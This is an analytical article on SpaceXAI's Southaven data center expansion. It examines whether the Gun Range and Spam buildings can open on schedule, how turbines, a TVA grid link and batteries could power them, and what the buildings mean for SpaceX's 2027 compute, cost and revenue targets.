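In a more recent post, on 6 December, Musk predicted that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, which put most of the growth after his deadline for Gun Range. If he meant to include that building in the increase, he effectively extended its deadline by up to five weeks. He gave no chip count for either site and did not say whether any racks had started.

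A chip count would be more useful than another date. If Musk reported 110,000 chips at Gun Range, that would mean one block was working, which would roughly match Epoch AI's size estimate but come earlier than it forecast. A report of 220,000 would mean a full building, and outsiders could check that against the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's thermal drone images could settle the question sooner than a clear satellite photograph.

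## Whether there is enough electricity for the new chips

If SpaceXAI filled Gun Range and Spam with the planned 420,000 chips, the two buildings would need about 1,340 megawatts at full load, including cooling. The city of San Diego uses an average of about 800 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 has run almost entirely on SpaceXAI's own gas turbines, many of which the company has agreed to remove by July 2027. SpaceXAI is also building permanent turbines and a connection to the public grid, but it hasn't said how much of either is working.

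### What the chips need

SpaceX's prospectus gives a ratio of 2 kilowatts of server power per GB300, so 420,000 chips need 840 megawatts. Networking and other equipment add 14%, according to Epoch AI, which brings the IT power to roughly 960 megawatts. Epoch AI adds another 40% for cooling and losses to get the total site power.

| Load | Chips | Server power | IT power | Total site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
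| Gun Range | 220,000 | 440 MW | 500 MW | 700 MW |
| Spam | 200,000 | 400 MW | 460 MW | 640 MW |
| Both new buildings | 420,000 | 840 MW | 960 MW | 1,340 MW |
| All five buildings | 1,190,000 | 2,370 MW | 2,700 MW | 3,780 MW |

The total for all five buildings uses 1.9 kilowatts per chip for the 110,000 older GB200s.

The power plant has to supply the amount in the last column. If cooling and losses added only 20%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the two new buildings would need 1,150 megawatts instead of 1,340.

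Musk's promised doubling would bring IT power to about 2,490 megawatts, within 8% of what all 1.19 million chips would need. Epoch AI forecasts 1,776 megawatts, which is more than 900 megawatts short. It expects Gun Range and Spam to add 530 megawatts, enough to run only about 230,000 of their 420,000 chips.

Besides a partial opening, Epoch AI may expect a shortage of electricity or cooling. In August, when its forecast covered only the three earlier buildings, Epoch AI predicted that the site would have enough power infrastructure for 1.5 gigawatts of IT power by February 2027. If electricity is the limit, Musk could be right about the number of chips and Epoch AI about the megawatts. In that case, SpaceXAI would have all 420,000 chips in place but could run little more than half of them.

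### The turbines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. When the NAACP asked a court to shut down the turbines in Southaven, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data company Cleanview.

The site had 18 temporary turbines in summer 2025 and 27, with a capacity of about 495 megawatts, by the end of that year. In mid-May 2026 Cleanview counted about 59 in satellite images and estimated their capacity at 1.3 gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in 2025 that Solaris, the rental company, expected to have just over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including about 240 megawatts for Colossus 1. SpaceXAI therefore found other suppliers and added capacity about a year faster than Solaris had planned.

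Gaffney reports 69 temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts by July. That capacity may be too high. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in May, averaging 22 megawatts each, so the ten added since then would have to total 475 megawatts, or almost 48 each. If they were the same size as the others, the total was about 1,520 megawatts. SemiAnalysis gave "more than 1,200" megawatts for the same 69 turbines, which is consistent with either figure.

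SpaceXAI has begun to remove the turbines. At the end of August it said it had "successfully powered down" 11 of them (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). These probably came from the original 27, which had the earliest deadlines. If so, the shutdowns removed about 200 megawatts, based on that group's average of 18 megawatts each.

The rest of the original 27 turbines will stop at the end of December. SpaceXAI will then have the 42 turbines from 2026, with about 1,280 megawatts if Gaffney's total is right.

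The 41 permanent turbines that are meant to replace the temporary fleet are of three types, which Cleanview lists.

| Model | Number | Output of each | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| Total | 41 | | 1,240 MW |

Cleanview found none of these in place in mid-May. Gaffney, citing MDEQ, reports that at least 27 were under construction by July. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines to power Mississippi data* describes machines that match the PE6000s in number and type, since ProEnergy builds that model around the core of an aircraft engine. If both Cleanview and Tom's Hardware are right, those eight arrived after mid-May. They alone could supply almost a third of the permanent plant's output.

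However, construction was behind schedule in July, and SpaceXAI has not announced how many of the permanent turbines are producing electricity.

SpaceXAI also can't count on running both turbine fleets at full strength, because it has to retire temporary turbines as the permanent ones start up. Together, the 42 temporary and 41 permanent turbines could generate at most about 2,520 megawatts. Repairs would reduce the available power further, so a plant without a grid connection needs spare turbines.

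### The gas supply

More turbines can't generate more electricity without more gas. Cleanview notes in its profile, which uses data from May, that Colossus 2 had no large gas pipeline and relied on "a small domestic natural gas line".

That description is hard to reconcile with the size of the plant. Small gas turbines convert roughly 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 1.3 gigawatts would take about 290 million cubic feet of gas a day. Either the line is bigger than "small" suggests, or the turbines couldn't all run at full power. Gun Range and Spam would need another 300 million cubic feet a day at full load, so SpaceXAI would have to roughly double the supply it needed in May.

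A combined-cycle plant would generate more electricity from the same gas line, because it uses the turbines' hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second generator. Such plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient as portable turbines, according to Gaffney. But they take much longer to build. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told Gaffney that the "quick and dirty approach" of using portable turbines makes SpaceXAI burn far more gas than necessary.

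SpaceXAI has a financial reason to accept the waste. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so delaying 300 megawatts by a year would cost the company $3 billion or more in revenue. It can buy extra gas for much less than that, as long as the line can deliver it.

### The grid connection

Two public utilities could supply Colossus 2. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) generates most of the region's electricity and runs its long-distance lines. The city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) buys power from TVA and distributes it locally.

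MLGW supplies very little power to Colossus 2, if any. In August it was providing less than 160 megawatts to the campuses on Tulane Road and Paul R. Lowry Road (Colossus 1) combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), which cites the Memphis Commercial Appeal. Colossus 1 was already taking 150 megawatts in May 2025. Cleanview thinks a new substation has since raised the supply available at Colossus 1 to 300 megawatts, but it found no utility power at Colossus 2.

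TVA matters much more. On 29 November Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts) and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

Engineers use such high voltages because a line can carry the same power with less current, and the losses rise with the square of the current. A gigawatt takes about 1,150 amperes in each of the line's three conductors at 500 kilovolts, compared with almost 17,000 at 34.5 kilovolts, a common medium voltage. The turbines send their power to the buildings over medium-voltage lines, which works because the distances are short.

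Musk's figure of one gigawatt is plausible. In May 2025 MLGW was studying grid connections for Colossus 2 of between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, although xAI had not yet made a final request. TVA is also building 4,120 megawatts of new capacity (TVA, 2026), and one gigawatt would use nearly a quarter of that.

TVA has confirmed much less. Its press release of 20 August recorded only that the board had "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without naming the customer. The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech, SpaceXAI's affiliate. Because 100 megawatts is only a minimum, the board may have approved slightly more than that or almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA about a 500-kilovolt link.

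The date is even less clear. Musk wrote that SpaceX was "connecting" the site, which could mean that work had just begun or was nearly finished. TVA's Dan Pratt said that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers itself. The company has shown that it can build quickly, but it has to buy the transformers from manufacturers, who often need two years or more to deliver one for 500 kilovolts. The board gave its approval only 14 weeks before Musk's post, so the date depends largely on when the company ordered the transformers or whether it found some ready-made.

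The doubling that Musk predicted a week after that post would take another 1,500 to 1,740 megawatts at the site. Even if TVA delivered 1,000 megawatts by early January, SpaceXAI would need 500 to 740 megawatts from new turbines.

### What the batteries can do

Colossus 2 has one of the world's largest battery installations. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks. SemiAnalysis later put the number at 1,377. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the capacity as 5.9 gigawatt-hours, or about 4.3 megawatt-hours per Megapack. They say this capacity is "already being installed", so some of it may not be in use yet.

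The batteries' first purpose is to smooth the load. AI training can swing "from full load to nearly idle in fractions of a second", according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). The swings are large because the chips pause for data at almost the same moment.

A turbine can't follow such fast changes. When demand suddenly drops, the turbine keeps pushing with the same force for a moment, so the generator speeds up, and it slows down when demand jumps. Either change shifts the frequency of the current. If the frequency shifts too far, safety equipment disconnects the generator. The remaining generators then have to carry its share, and they may disconnect too.

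A battery can react within milliseconds. It absorbs the surplus when demand drops and returns it when demand rises, so the turbines see a nearly steady load. This takes very little storage capacity. If demand dropped by 300 megawatts for half a second, the batteries would have to absorb about 42 kilowatt-hours, or 1% of what one Megapack can hold. But they would have to absorb it at a rate of 300 megawatts, and Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 imply that a single Megapack can handle only 1 to 1.9 megawatts, depending on the date. The 1,377 Megapacks could therefore charge or discharge at roughly 1,400 to 2,700 megawatts, more than enough for the swings at Gun Range.

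Developers can also smooth the load by having the chips do useless calculations while they wait. This needs no batteries, but it wastes electricity, and SpaceXAI has little to spare.

The batteries also act as a reserve. If a 50-megawatt turbine fails and another needs ten minutes to start, the batteries need to supply only about 8 megawatt-hours during the wait. SpaceXAI can therefore keep fewer turbines idling as backups and use more of its fleet for the chips.

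Finally, the batteries can cover peaks that last for hours, which may be useful once the TVA link is working. Demand in the region peaks on very cold mornings, and utilities often reserve the right to reduce supply to large customers at such times. TVA has not disclosed the terms of its agreement with MZX Tech. If TVA cut off a full gigawatt, the batteries could replace it for almost six hours.

The batteries can't make up for a lasting shortage, because they don't generate electricity. SemiAnalysis sees a possible gap of more than 300 megawatts between supply and demand. Full batteries could cover 300 megawatts for about 20 hours (5,900 megawatt-hours ÷ 300 megawatts). Recharging them would then take about 22 hours with a surplus of 300 megawatts, since perhaps 10% of the energy is lost in charging and discharging. If demand exceeds supply around the clock, the batteries can't recharge,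 so they only postpone the shortage until the next day.

The batteries are more useful if demand varies over the day. If the site were 300 megawatts short for eight hours, the batteries would supply 2,400 megawatt-hours, and a surplus of about 170 megawatts during the other 16 hours would recharge them. Spam's load may vary this way because people use chatbots less at night, but Gun Range's won't, since SpaceXAI will want to train models day and night.

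To close a lasting gap, SpaceXAI needs more generators or more grid power. SpaceX's plans include moving mobile turbines between sites, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In April 2026 the company agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and it had already signed other turbine orders worth $925 million, according to Cleanview. It may already have been using some of this equipment in Southaven.

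Bringing more turbines to Southaven would be legally risky after Judge Brown's October ruling, and moving them also takes power away from another site. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 9 gigawatts of data centers coming online under Musk's management and more than 8 gigawatts of power for them, so the company has little spare power at its other sites.

### How much load the supply can carry

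The table shows how much IT power each combination of sources could support if every turbine ran at full output. The lower figure assumes that cooling and losses add 40%, and the higher figure assumes 20%.

| Supply | Capacity | IT power it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 42 temporary turbines (January 2027) | 1,280 MW | 910–1,070 MW |
| The same plus all 41 permanent turbines | 2,520 MW | 1,800–2,100 MW |
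| The same plus a gigawatt from TVA | 3,520 MW | 2,510–2,930 MW |
| 41 permanent turbines alone (after July 2027) | 1,240 MW | 890–1,030 MW |
| The same plus a gigawatt from TVA | 2,240 MW | 1,600–1,870 MW |

The 42 temporary turbines can't supply the 1,246 megawatts that Epoch AI already counts at Colossus 2. In January, SpaceXAI would need another 215 to 465 megawatts from permanent turbines or TVA to run its existing buildings at full load. If the temporary fleet is as small as Cleanview's average suggests, SpaceXAI would need about 250 megawatts more.

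Once both turbine fleets allowed by the state are complete, the site could support Epoch AI's forecast of 1,776 megawatts, though with almost nothing to spare if cooling needs as much power as Epoch AI assumes. Running all 420,000 new chips alongside the existing load would take about 2,200 megawatts of IT power, and Musk's doubling would take about 2,490. The turbines could not support either, even with efficient cooling, so both depend on TVA delivering a large part of the promised gigawatt.

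Epoch AI estimates that data centers use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so SpaceXAI might need less electricity. If Colossus 2 averaged 80% with all the new chips, it would use about 2,470 megawatts, just within the limit of the two turbine fleets, and the batteries could cover the peaks. But the turbines need maintenance, so their average output would also fall below the maximum. A long training run could also keep Gun Range close to full power for weeks, far longer than the batteries last.

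The company could also limit the power of each chip. Cutting a GPU's power by 10% usually slows it by less than 10%. Across the whole site, with all the new chips installed, such a cut would save about 300 megawatts, roughly the shortfall that SemiAnalysis estimates. This would be the easiest way to run all 420,000 chips, and it would still allow Musk to call both buildings operational.

There is probably enough electricity for a partial opening in December. A block of 110,000 GB300s needs about 300 to 350 megawatts, including cooling. The eight PE6000s could supply that if they are running and the older buildings don't need their output. SpaceXAI could also open a new building without adding to the total load by moving work there from an older one.

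Supplying enough power will be harder once the last temporary turbines are removed in July 2027, because that comes in the heat of summer. The 41 permanent turbines alone can't power even the existing buildings. With a gigawatt from TVA, they could meet Epoch AI's forecast only if cooling and losses added no more than about a quarter to demand. SpaceXAI has ordered five much larger turbines, totaling 1,900 megawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. These would be enough for all 420,000 new chips, but they aren't among the 41 in the air permit and would need far more gas than a small line can carry.

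## What the two buildings contribute to the 2027 target

SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 across all its sites. Gun Range and Spam would together provide just under one gigawatt if SpaceXAI filled both. If they open on time, they will count toward the 2026 total instead. They matter for 2027 mainly as a source of cash and as a test of how fast SpaceX can build.

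### How the target has grown

Published figures for 2027 range from 6 to 20 gigawatts, partly because they measure different things. Some give the capacity SpaceX would add during the year, and others give its total capacity at year-end. Some cover only computing equipment, while others also include the power and cooling that support it.

Musk gave his first figures on the August earnings call, and SpaceX (2026) published the transcript. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared three transcripts of the October call in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

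| Date in 2026 | Who gave it | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Musk | "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW" | Total computing at the end of 2027 |
| 4 August | Musk | 20 GW planned, about 15 GW expected | Total power and cooling at the end of 2027 |
| 7 August | SemiAnalysis | 6–8 GW, possibly well over 10 GW | Computing added in 2027 |
| 20 October | Musk | 10 GW | Computing added in 2027 |
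| 20 October | Musk | At least 13 GW | Total computing at the end of 2027 |
| 20 October | Musk | 20 GW planned | Power and cooling added |
| 3 November | SemiAnalysis | About 13 GW | Probably total computing at the end of 2027 |

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in August that Musk "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 gigawatts. Musk didn't give that range on the call, but it fits what he did say. A total of 8 to 10 gigawatts, minus the 2 that SpaceX then expected to have at the end of 2026, leaves 6 to 8.

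By October, Musk was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts and said he would be surprised if the total were below 13 gigawatts. He also saw a small chance of more than 20 gigawatts of computing.

The new figure, which Knuhtsen and colleagues describe as "~13GW in 2027", is more likely total capacity than capacity added that year, despite the wording. SpaceX hopes to have 3 gigawatts by New Year, and another 10 would make 13. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* calls those 3 gigawatts "existing", but SpaceX had reported only 1.7.

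The power and cooling figures are higher because Musk wants more of both than the chips need. GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them, so leaving a GPU idle for lack of power wastes more money than leaving a chiller unused. In August he expected about a quarter of the projects to run late, which reduced the 20-gigawatt figure to 15.

The same discount helps check the October plan. With cooling and losses included, 10 gigawatts of new computing would need 12 to 14 gigawatts of power. If SpaceX planned 20 gigawatts and a quarter came late, it would have 15 on time. That would be enough, but with much less to spare than Musk's "far in excess" suggests.

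### Where Gun Range and Spam fit

SpaceX's nameplate capacity was 1.0 gigawatts at the end of March 2026, according to Bavto (2026), and grew to 1.7 by 30 September. The company expects 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's second-quarter filing defines nameplate capacity as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the quarter multiplied by their "all-in" power draw. The figure leaves out cooling, power losses and other loads in the building. If the racks at Gun Range are installed by 31 December, SpaceX can probably count them even if the building isn't running, so a good year-end figure wouldn't prove that Musk met his date.

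The October forecast may also indicate how much of Minihard SpaceX expected to fill that month. EconoTimes reports that Johnsen expected nearly 2 gigawatts by the end of October, but Cape Fear Advisors found 2.2 gigawatts in two of the three transcripts. Minihard's 220,000 chips would add about 0.44 gigawatts of server power, raising the total from 1.7 to 2.14. The higher forecast would mean that SpaceX expected to fill the building in October, while "nearly 2" would leave roughly a third of it empty.

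The next table starts from 2 gigawatts at the end of October and adds about half a gigawatt for each new building.

| What opens by the end of 2026 | Capacity at the end of 2026 | Needed in 2027 to reach 13 GW | Part supplied by Gun Range and Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buildings | 3.0 GW | 10.0 GW | None |
| Only Gun Range | 2.5 GW | 10.5 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Neither | 2.0 GW | 11.0 GW | 1.0 GW |

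In every case, SpaceX still needs 10 gigawatts from other buildings. A delay would make one of Musk's promises easier to keep, because chips that aren't ready by the end of December would count toward the capacity added in 2027.

At full size, the two buildings would equal 9.6% of the 10-gigawatt target. At the size Epoch AI forecasts for their opening, they would equal about 5%. Including cooling, the full-size buildings would need 1.34 gigawatts of power, or 9% of the 15 gigawatts Musk expected in August.

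The 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 equal about 20 buildings the size of Gun Range, or one every 18 days. On the October call, SpaceX gave a rate of roughly 200,000 GB300s a month, or 0.4 gigawatts. At that rate, Gun Range and Spam would each take about a month. The 2027 plan requires more than 0.8 gigawatts every month for a year. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the entire third quarter of 2026.

### A new generation of chips

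SpaceX plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for its future capacity, so Gun Range and Spam are probably among its last big GB300 projects. The Decoder estimates that the August target could require more than two million Rubin GPUs. The larger October target would probably need at least half a million more.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX's chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer today. Nvidia's sales are growing, so SpaceX's share of its 2027 revenue would be smaller, but Nvidia would still have to favor SpaceX over buyers with longer histories and more cash.

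Musk expects to get a large share of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, based on what he called an "understanding". He gave no number and didn't mention a contract. Knuhtsen and colleagues provide some independent support for a big order. They say they told clients on 23 June, six weeks before the call, that an order for 5 to 10 gigawatts was circulating among suppliers.

Memory chips could be the tighter limit. On the same call, Musk said that memory was holding the industry back, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. Nvidia can't ship a GPU without a large amount of fast memory. SpaceX can't make memory factories expand faster, though it can outbid other buyers for part of the supply.

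The change of chip also makes the next buildings less like Gun Range. Stock Alarm (2026), which published the August call's opening remarks, quotes Musk on a simplified Rubin computer that SpaceX is designing for satellites and also wants to use on the ground. Musk expects it to cost less and work better than a standard rack. But it would be a new product, and technicians would install thousands in the year it is introduced, when they have the least experience of what goes wrong.

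### Where the other 10 gigawatts could come from

The next site is Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus at the southern tip of Texas, where the company plans to spend $24 billion on data centers. If the two gigawatts of new sites that SemiAnalysis identified in September include both Gun Range and Spam, at least one gigawatt is left for Starbase. SpaceX already controls land there and has construction crews nearby, which should save time.

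A second project is a $50 billion campus near Willcox, Arizona, with a hearing due on 9 December.

The third possibility is TeraFab, Musk's planned chip factory in Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at 100 million square feet, about 150 times the floor area of Gun Range, and more than 10 gigawatts. They think it will probably include a data center for outside customers, and cite a recording of SpaceX representatives talking to officials in Grimes County. The factory's own chips won't help with the 2027 target, because SpaceX doesn't expect to make them in volume until 2028.

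The $74 billion budgeted for Starbase and Arizona gives a rough idea of the sites' size. If it covers everything, including chips, it would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. At the lowest cost Cape Fear Advisors considers possible, it would pay for 3.3 gigawatts, about a third of the 10 gigawatts. The sites could be much larger if the budgets leave out the chips, which are usually the most expensive part of a data center.

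SemiAnalysis is nevertheless optimistic, and the 3.6 gigawatts it counted under construction are encouraging because SpaceX could complete more than that in a year. If SpaceX always had 3.6 gigawatts under construction and finished each building in four months, as SemiAnalysis projects for Gun Range, it would complete 10.8 gigawatts a year. If each building took six months, it would complete 7.2 gigawatts.

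The calculation assumes that SpaceX starts a new building whenever it finishes one, with land, permits, workers and power ready each time. It also leaves out the weeks between finishing a building and running its chips. The 3.6 gigawatts probably include Gun Range and Spam. Without them, about 2.6 gigawatts were under construction for 2027.

SemiAnalysis doesn't make clear whether the 9 gigawatts it has identified include the capacity SpaceX already runs. If they don't, SpaceX is about 1 gigawatt short of 10 gigawatts of new capacity. If they do, it is about 4 gigawatts short of 13 gigawatts in total.

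Even the identified sites, with about 8 gigawatts of supply, seem to be one gigawatt short of power. If the 9-gigawatt figure covers only computing equipment, the sites will need 10.8 to 12.6 gigawatts once cooling is included, and the shortfall will be about 3 to 5 gigawatts.

Most of the electricity would have to come from gas plants beside the data centers, as it has at Colossus 2. To supply 12 to 14 gigawatts, SpaceX would need 10 or 11 plants the size of the permanent one in Southaven, or more than 400 turbines. SemiAnalysis, which tracks more than 30 makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells, thinks suppliers have enough equipment. SpaceX would still have to outbid other data center companies for it.

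Permits may prove harder to get than turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to "scout all over the country" for land with access to gas and easy permitting. Opponents of those new sites can cite Judge Brown's ruling on the Southaven turbines from the start, although it doesn't bind courts in other states.

Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Musk in August how confident he was about "permitting, chips and turbines". Musk talked about Nvidia, his engineers and his plan to build more power capacity than he needed, but didn't mention permits.

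### Who would use the capacity

Musk expects to use about 10% of SpaceX's computing capacity to train Grok. The rest would run finished models or go to other companies. New Project Media (2026) reports that SpaceX is reserving most of its future capacity for outside customers.

Grok's 10% share of 3 gigawatts would be 0.3 gigawatts, but Gun Range alone has about 0.5. If SpaceXAI trained only Grok there, Grok would use more than 10% of the company's capacity until the total reached at least 5 gigawatts. Either Musk's 10% is a goal for later in 2027, or SpaceX expects to rent part of Gun Range to other developers for training.

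The existing leases show how much such capacity can earn. Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 per chip, compared with $3,800 for Anthropic. Part of the difference is that most of Anthropic's chips are the older ones at Colossus 1. Google also signed later, and Johnsen said in August that SpaceX was getting better terms with each agreement.

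No customer has publicly said it will use Spam. Anthropic and Google are obvious candidates because both serve many users and already rent from SpaceX. Reflection AI, the startup that signed a lease in June, is another. In July, SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over the six months starting in October, but it didn't name the customers in its August remarks. SpaceXAI could also keep Spam for Grok and for Cursor, the coding tool it bought in 2026.

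A full Spam would bring in about $9 billion a year at Anthropic's rate per chip and $20 billion at Google's. That revenue is probably the building's largest contribution to the 2027 target. At $22.5 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion would pay for another 0.4 to 0.9 gigawatts, before electricity and other running costs.

SpaceX has also been in talks with Microsoft. SemiAnalysis considers a lease of 3 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt per year realistic, but this is its own scenario, not a signed contract. Microsoft had already signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in 2026, mostly for capacity due in late 2027 and 2028. SpaceX could provide capacity before then.

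Such a high rent can make sense for a customer with a popular model. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from one gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models too, without paying to train them. At an ordinary rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the same gigawatt would cost about $12 billion a year. Customers pay SpaceX several times as much because it can deliver a large cluster within three to five months.

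This business is vulnerable because its premium depends on computing capacity being scarce. SpaceX's own 10 gigawatts would make it less scarce, and so would the data centers Microsoft expects from late 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic and Google can also cancel on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX owns the chips for years.

New Project Media reports that SpaceX signed $14.1 billion of cloud agreements in the second quarter, but Anthropic and Google together would pay almost twice that in a single year. The short notice for cancelling may explain the difference, since SpaceX may be counting only the payments that the two companies can't cancel.

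### What 10 gigawatts would cost

Cape Fear Advisors calculates a cost of $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt from SpaceX's figures. The low end is the AI share of SpaceX's planned fourth-quarter spending divided by the most capacity it expects to add that quarter. The high end is all of SpaceX's AI spending so far divided by the 1.7 gigawatts it had in September, which overstates the cost because some of the money went into unfinished buildings.

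SemiAnalysis uses $50 billion for capacity built in 2027, so its figure may reflect more expensive Rubin systems. The lower estimates are based on spending that went mostly to older chips.

Johnsen's claim that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. At the power ratios used for Gun Range, Google's rent is about $44 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, and Anthropic's is about $27 billion. The table shows how long SpaceX would need to earn back its investment at each rate, before electricity, staff and other running costs.

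| Cost per gigawatt | At Anthropic's rate | At Google's rate |
|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | 10 months | 6 months |
| $34.5 billion | 15 months | 9 months |
| $50 billion | 22 months | 14 months |

Johnsen's claim is plausible if future customers pay as much as Google and costs stay within Cape Fear's range. If costs reach $50 billion per gigawatt, the claim fails at both rates. SemiAnalysis says SpaceX can earn back its spending within a year by charging $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, but by its own cost estimate, that would take 12 to 20 months.

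Reaching 13 gigawatts would cost between $225 billion and $362 billion in 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after raising $85.7 billion from its stock offering and $25 billion from bonds. It used part of the bond money to repay a loan. It burned through $16 billion in the second quarter, The Information reports.

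金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. In August, Johnsen had expected spending to stay near the second quarter's $18.4 billion. The increase fits Musk's schedule, under which SpaceX would have to pay for many of the chips in Gun Range and Spam around this time. It could also include early payments for 2027.

Even the higher rate isn't enough to meet the target. The lowest cost estimate for 2027 works out to $56 billion a quarter. SpaceX can't pay for this from current profits, since its operating profit in the third quarter was $2.8 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion.

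SpaceX has borrowed $40 billion for chips, enough for 0.8 to 1.8 gigawatts at these costs. SemiAnalysis also expects Nvidia to lend SpaceX money or let it pay later, and thinks this explains why Musk committed to Nvidia after considering chips from Google and AMD. Leasing is another option. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX received $3.9 billion of equipment through other financing in the first half of 2026, which its reported capital expenditure doesn't include.

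The rest would have to come from growth. SpaceX expects its annualized revenue to reach $100 billion in December, up from $58 billion in the third quarter. In October, Musk predicted $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts $300 billion, assuming SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds.

If buildings finished early in 2027 earn back their cost within six to nine months, they can help pay for those finished in the fall. But this makes delays more damaging, because each late building also leaves less money for the next. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) quotes a warning of "increasing concern in the market" that AI infrastructure won't earn enough to justify the cash it needs. Lenders who share that concern could slow SpaceX down more than a turbine shortage could.

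### How much success in Southaven would prove

Gun Range is much better evidence about the 2027 target than Spam because it is new construction, like most of the planned capacity. Spam is a conversion, and the number of empty warehouses with enough gas and power nearby is limited. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX could also convert warehouses for 2027, but will mostly have to search for land.

Counting Minihard, a full Gun Range would mean that SpaceXAI had twice put up a large building on empty land in about five months and filled it with chips. That would be strong evidence about the parts of the job that are similar at every site, such as the shell, cooling and rack installation. It would also make the four-month build time behind SemiAnalysis's forecast much more believable.

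Gun Range would be weaker evidence about power in Arizona, because SpaceXAI had a power plant across the road, lenient zoning rules and a city willing to trade it the land. In Arizona, SpaceX would need to arrange the power, permits and land from the beginning, and four months may not be enough for any one of them.

To finish 20 buildings like Gun Range in a year, at four months each, SpaceX would also need six or seven under construction at any time. In October it was already asking for volunteers to help in just two cities. Experienced managers can't be in Texas, Arizona and Mississippi at once, so later sites may get less attention than Gun Range did.

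Failure in Southaven would be more informative than success. If SpaceXAI can't power a full Gun Range there by spring, even with so much of the supply already in place, it seems unlikely to power 20 such buildings elsewhere by the end of the year. A delay of a few weeks would matter much less, especially if the cause was specific to the site, such as a late transformer.

Starbase will be the next useful comparison. SpaceX has its own land and workers there, but not the Southaven power plant. SemiAnalysis published an image of the site taken on 29 October, so outsiders can time the work from an early stage. If SpaceX has a large building running there by early summer, that will make Musk's target look much more realistic than any result at Gun Range would.
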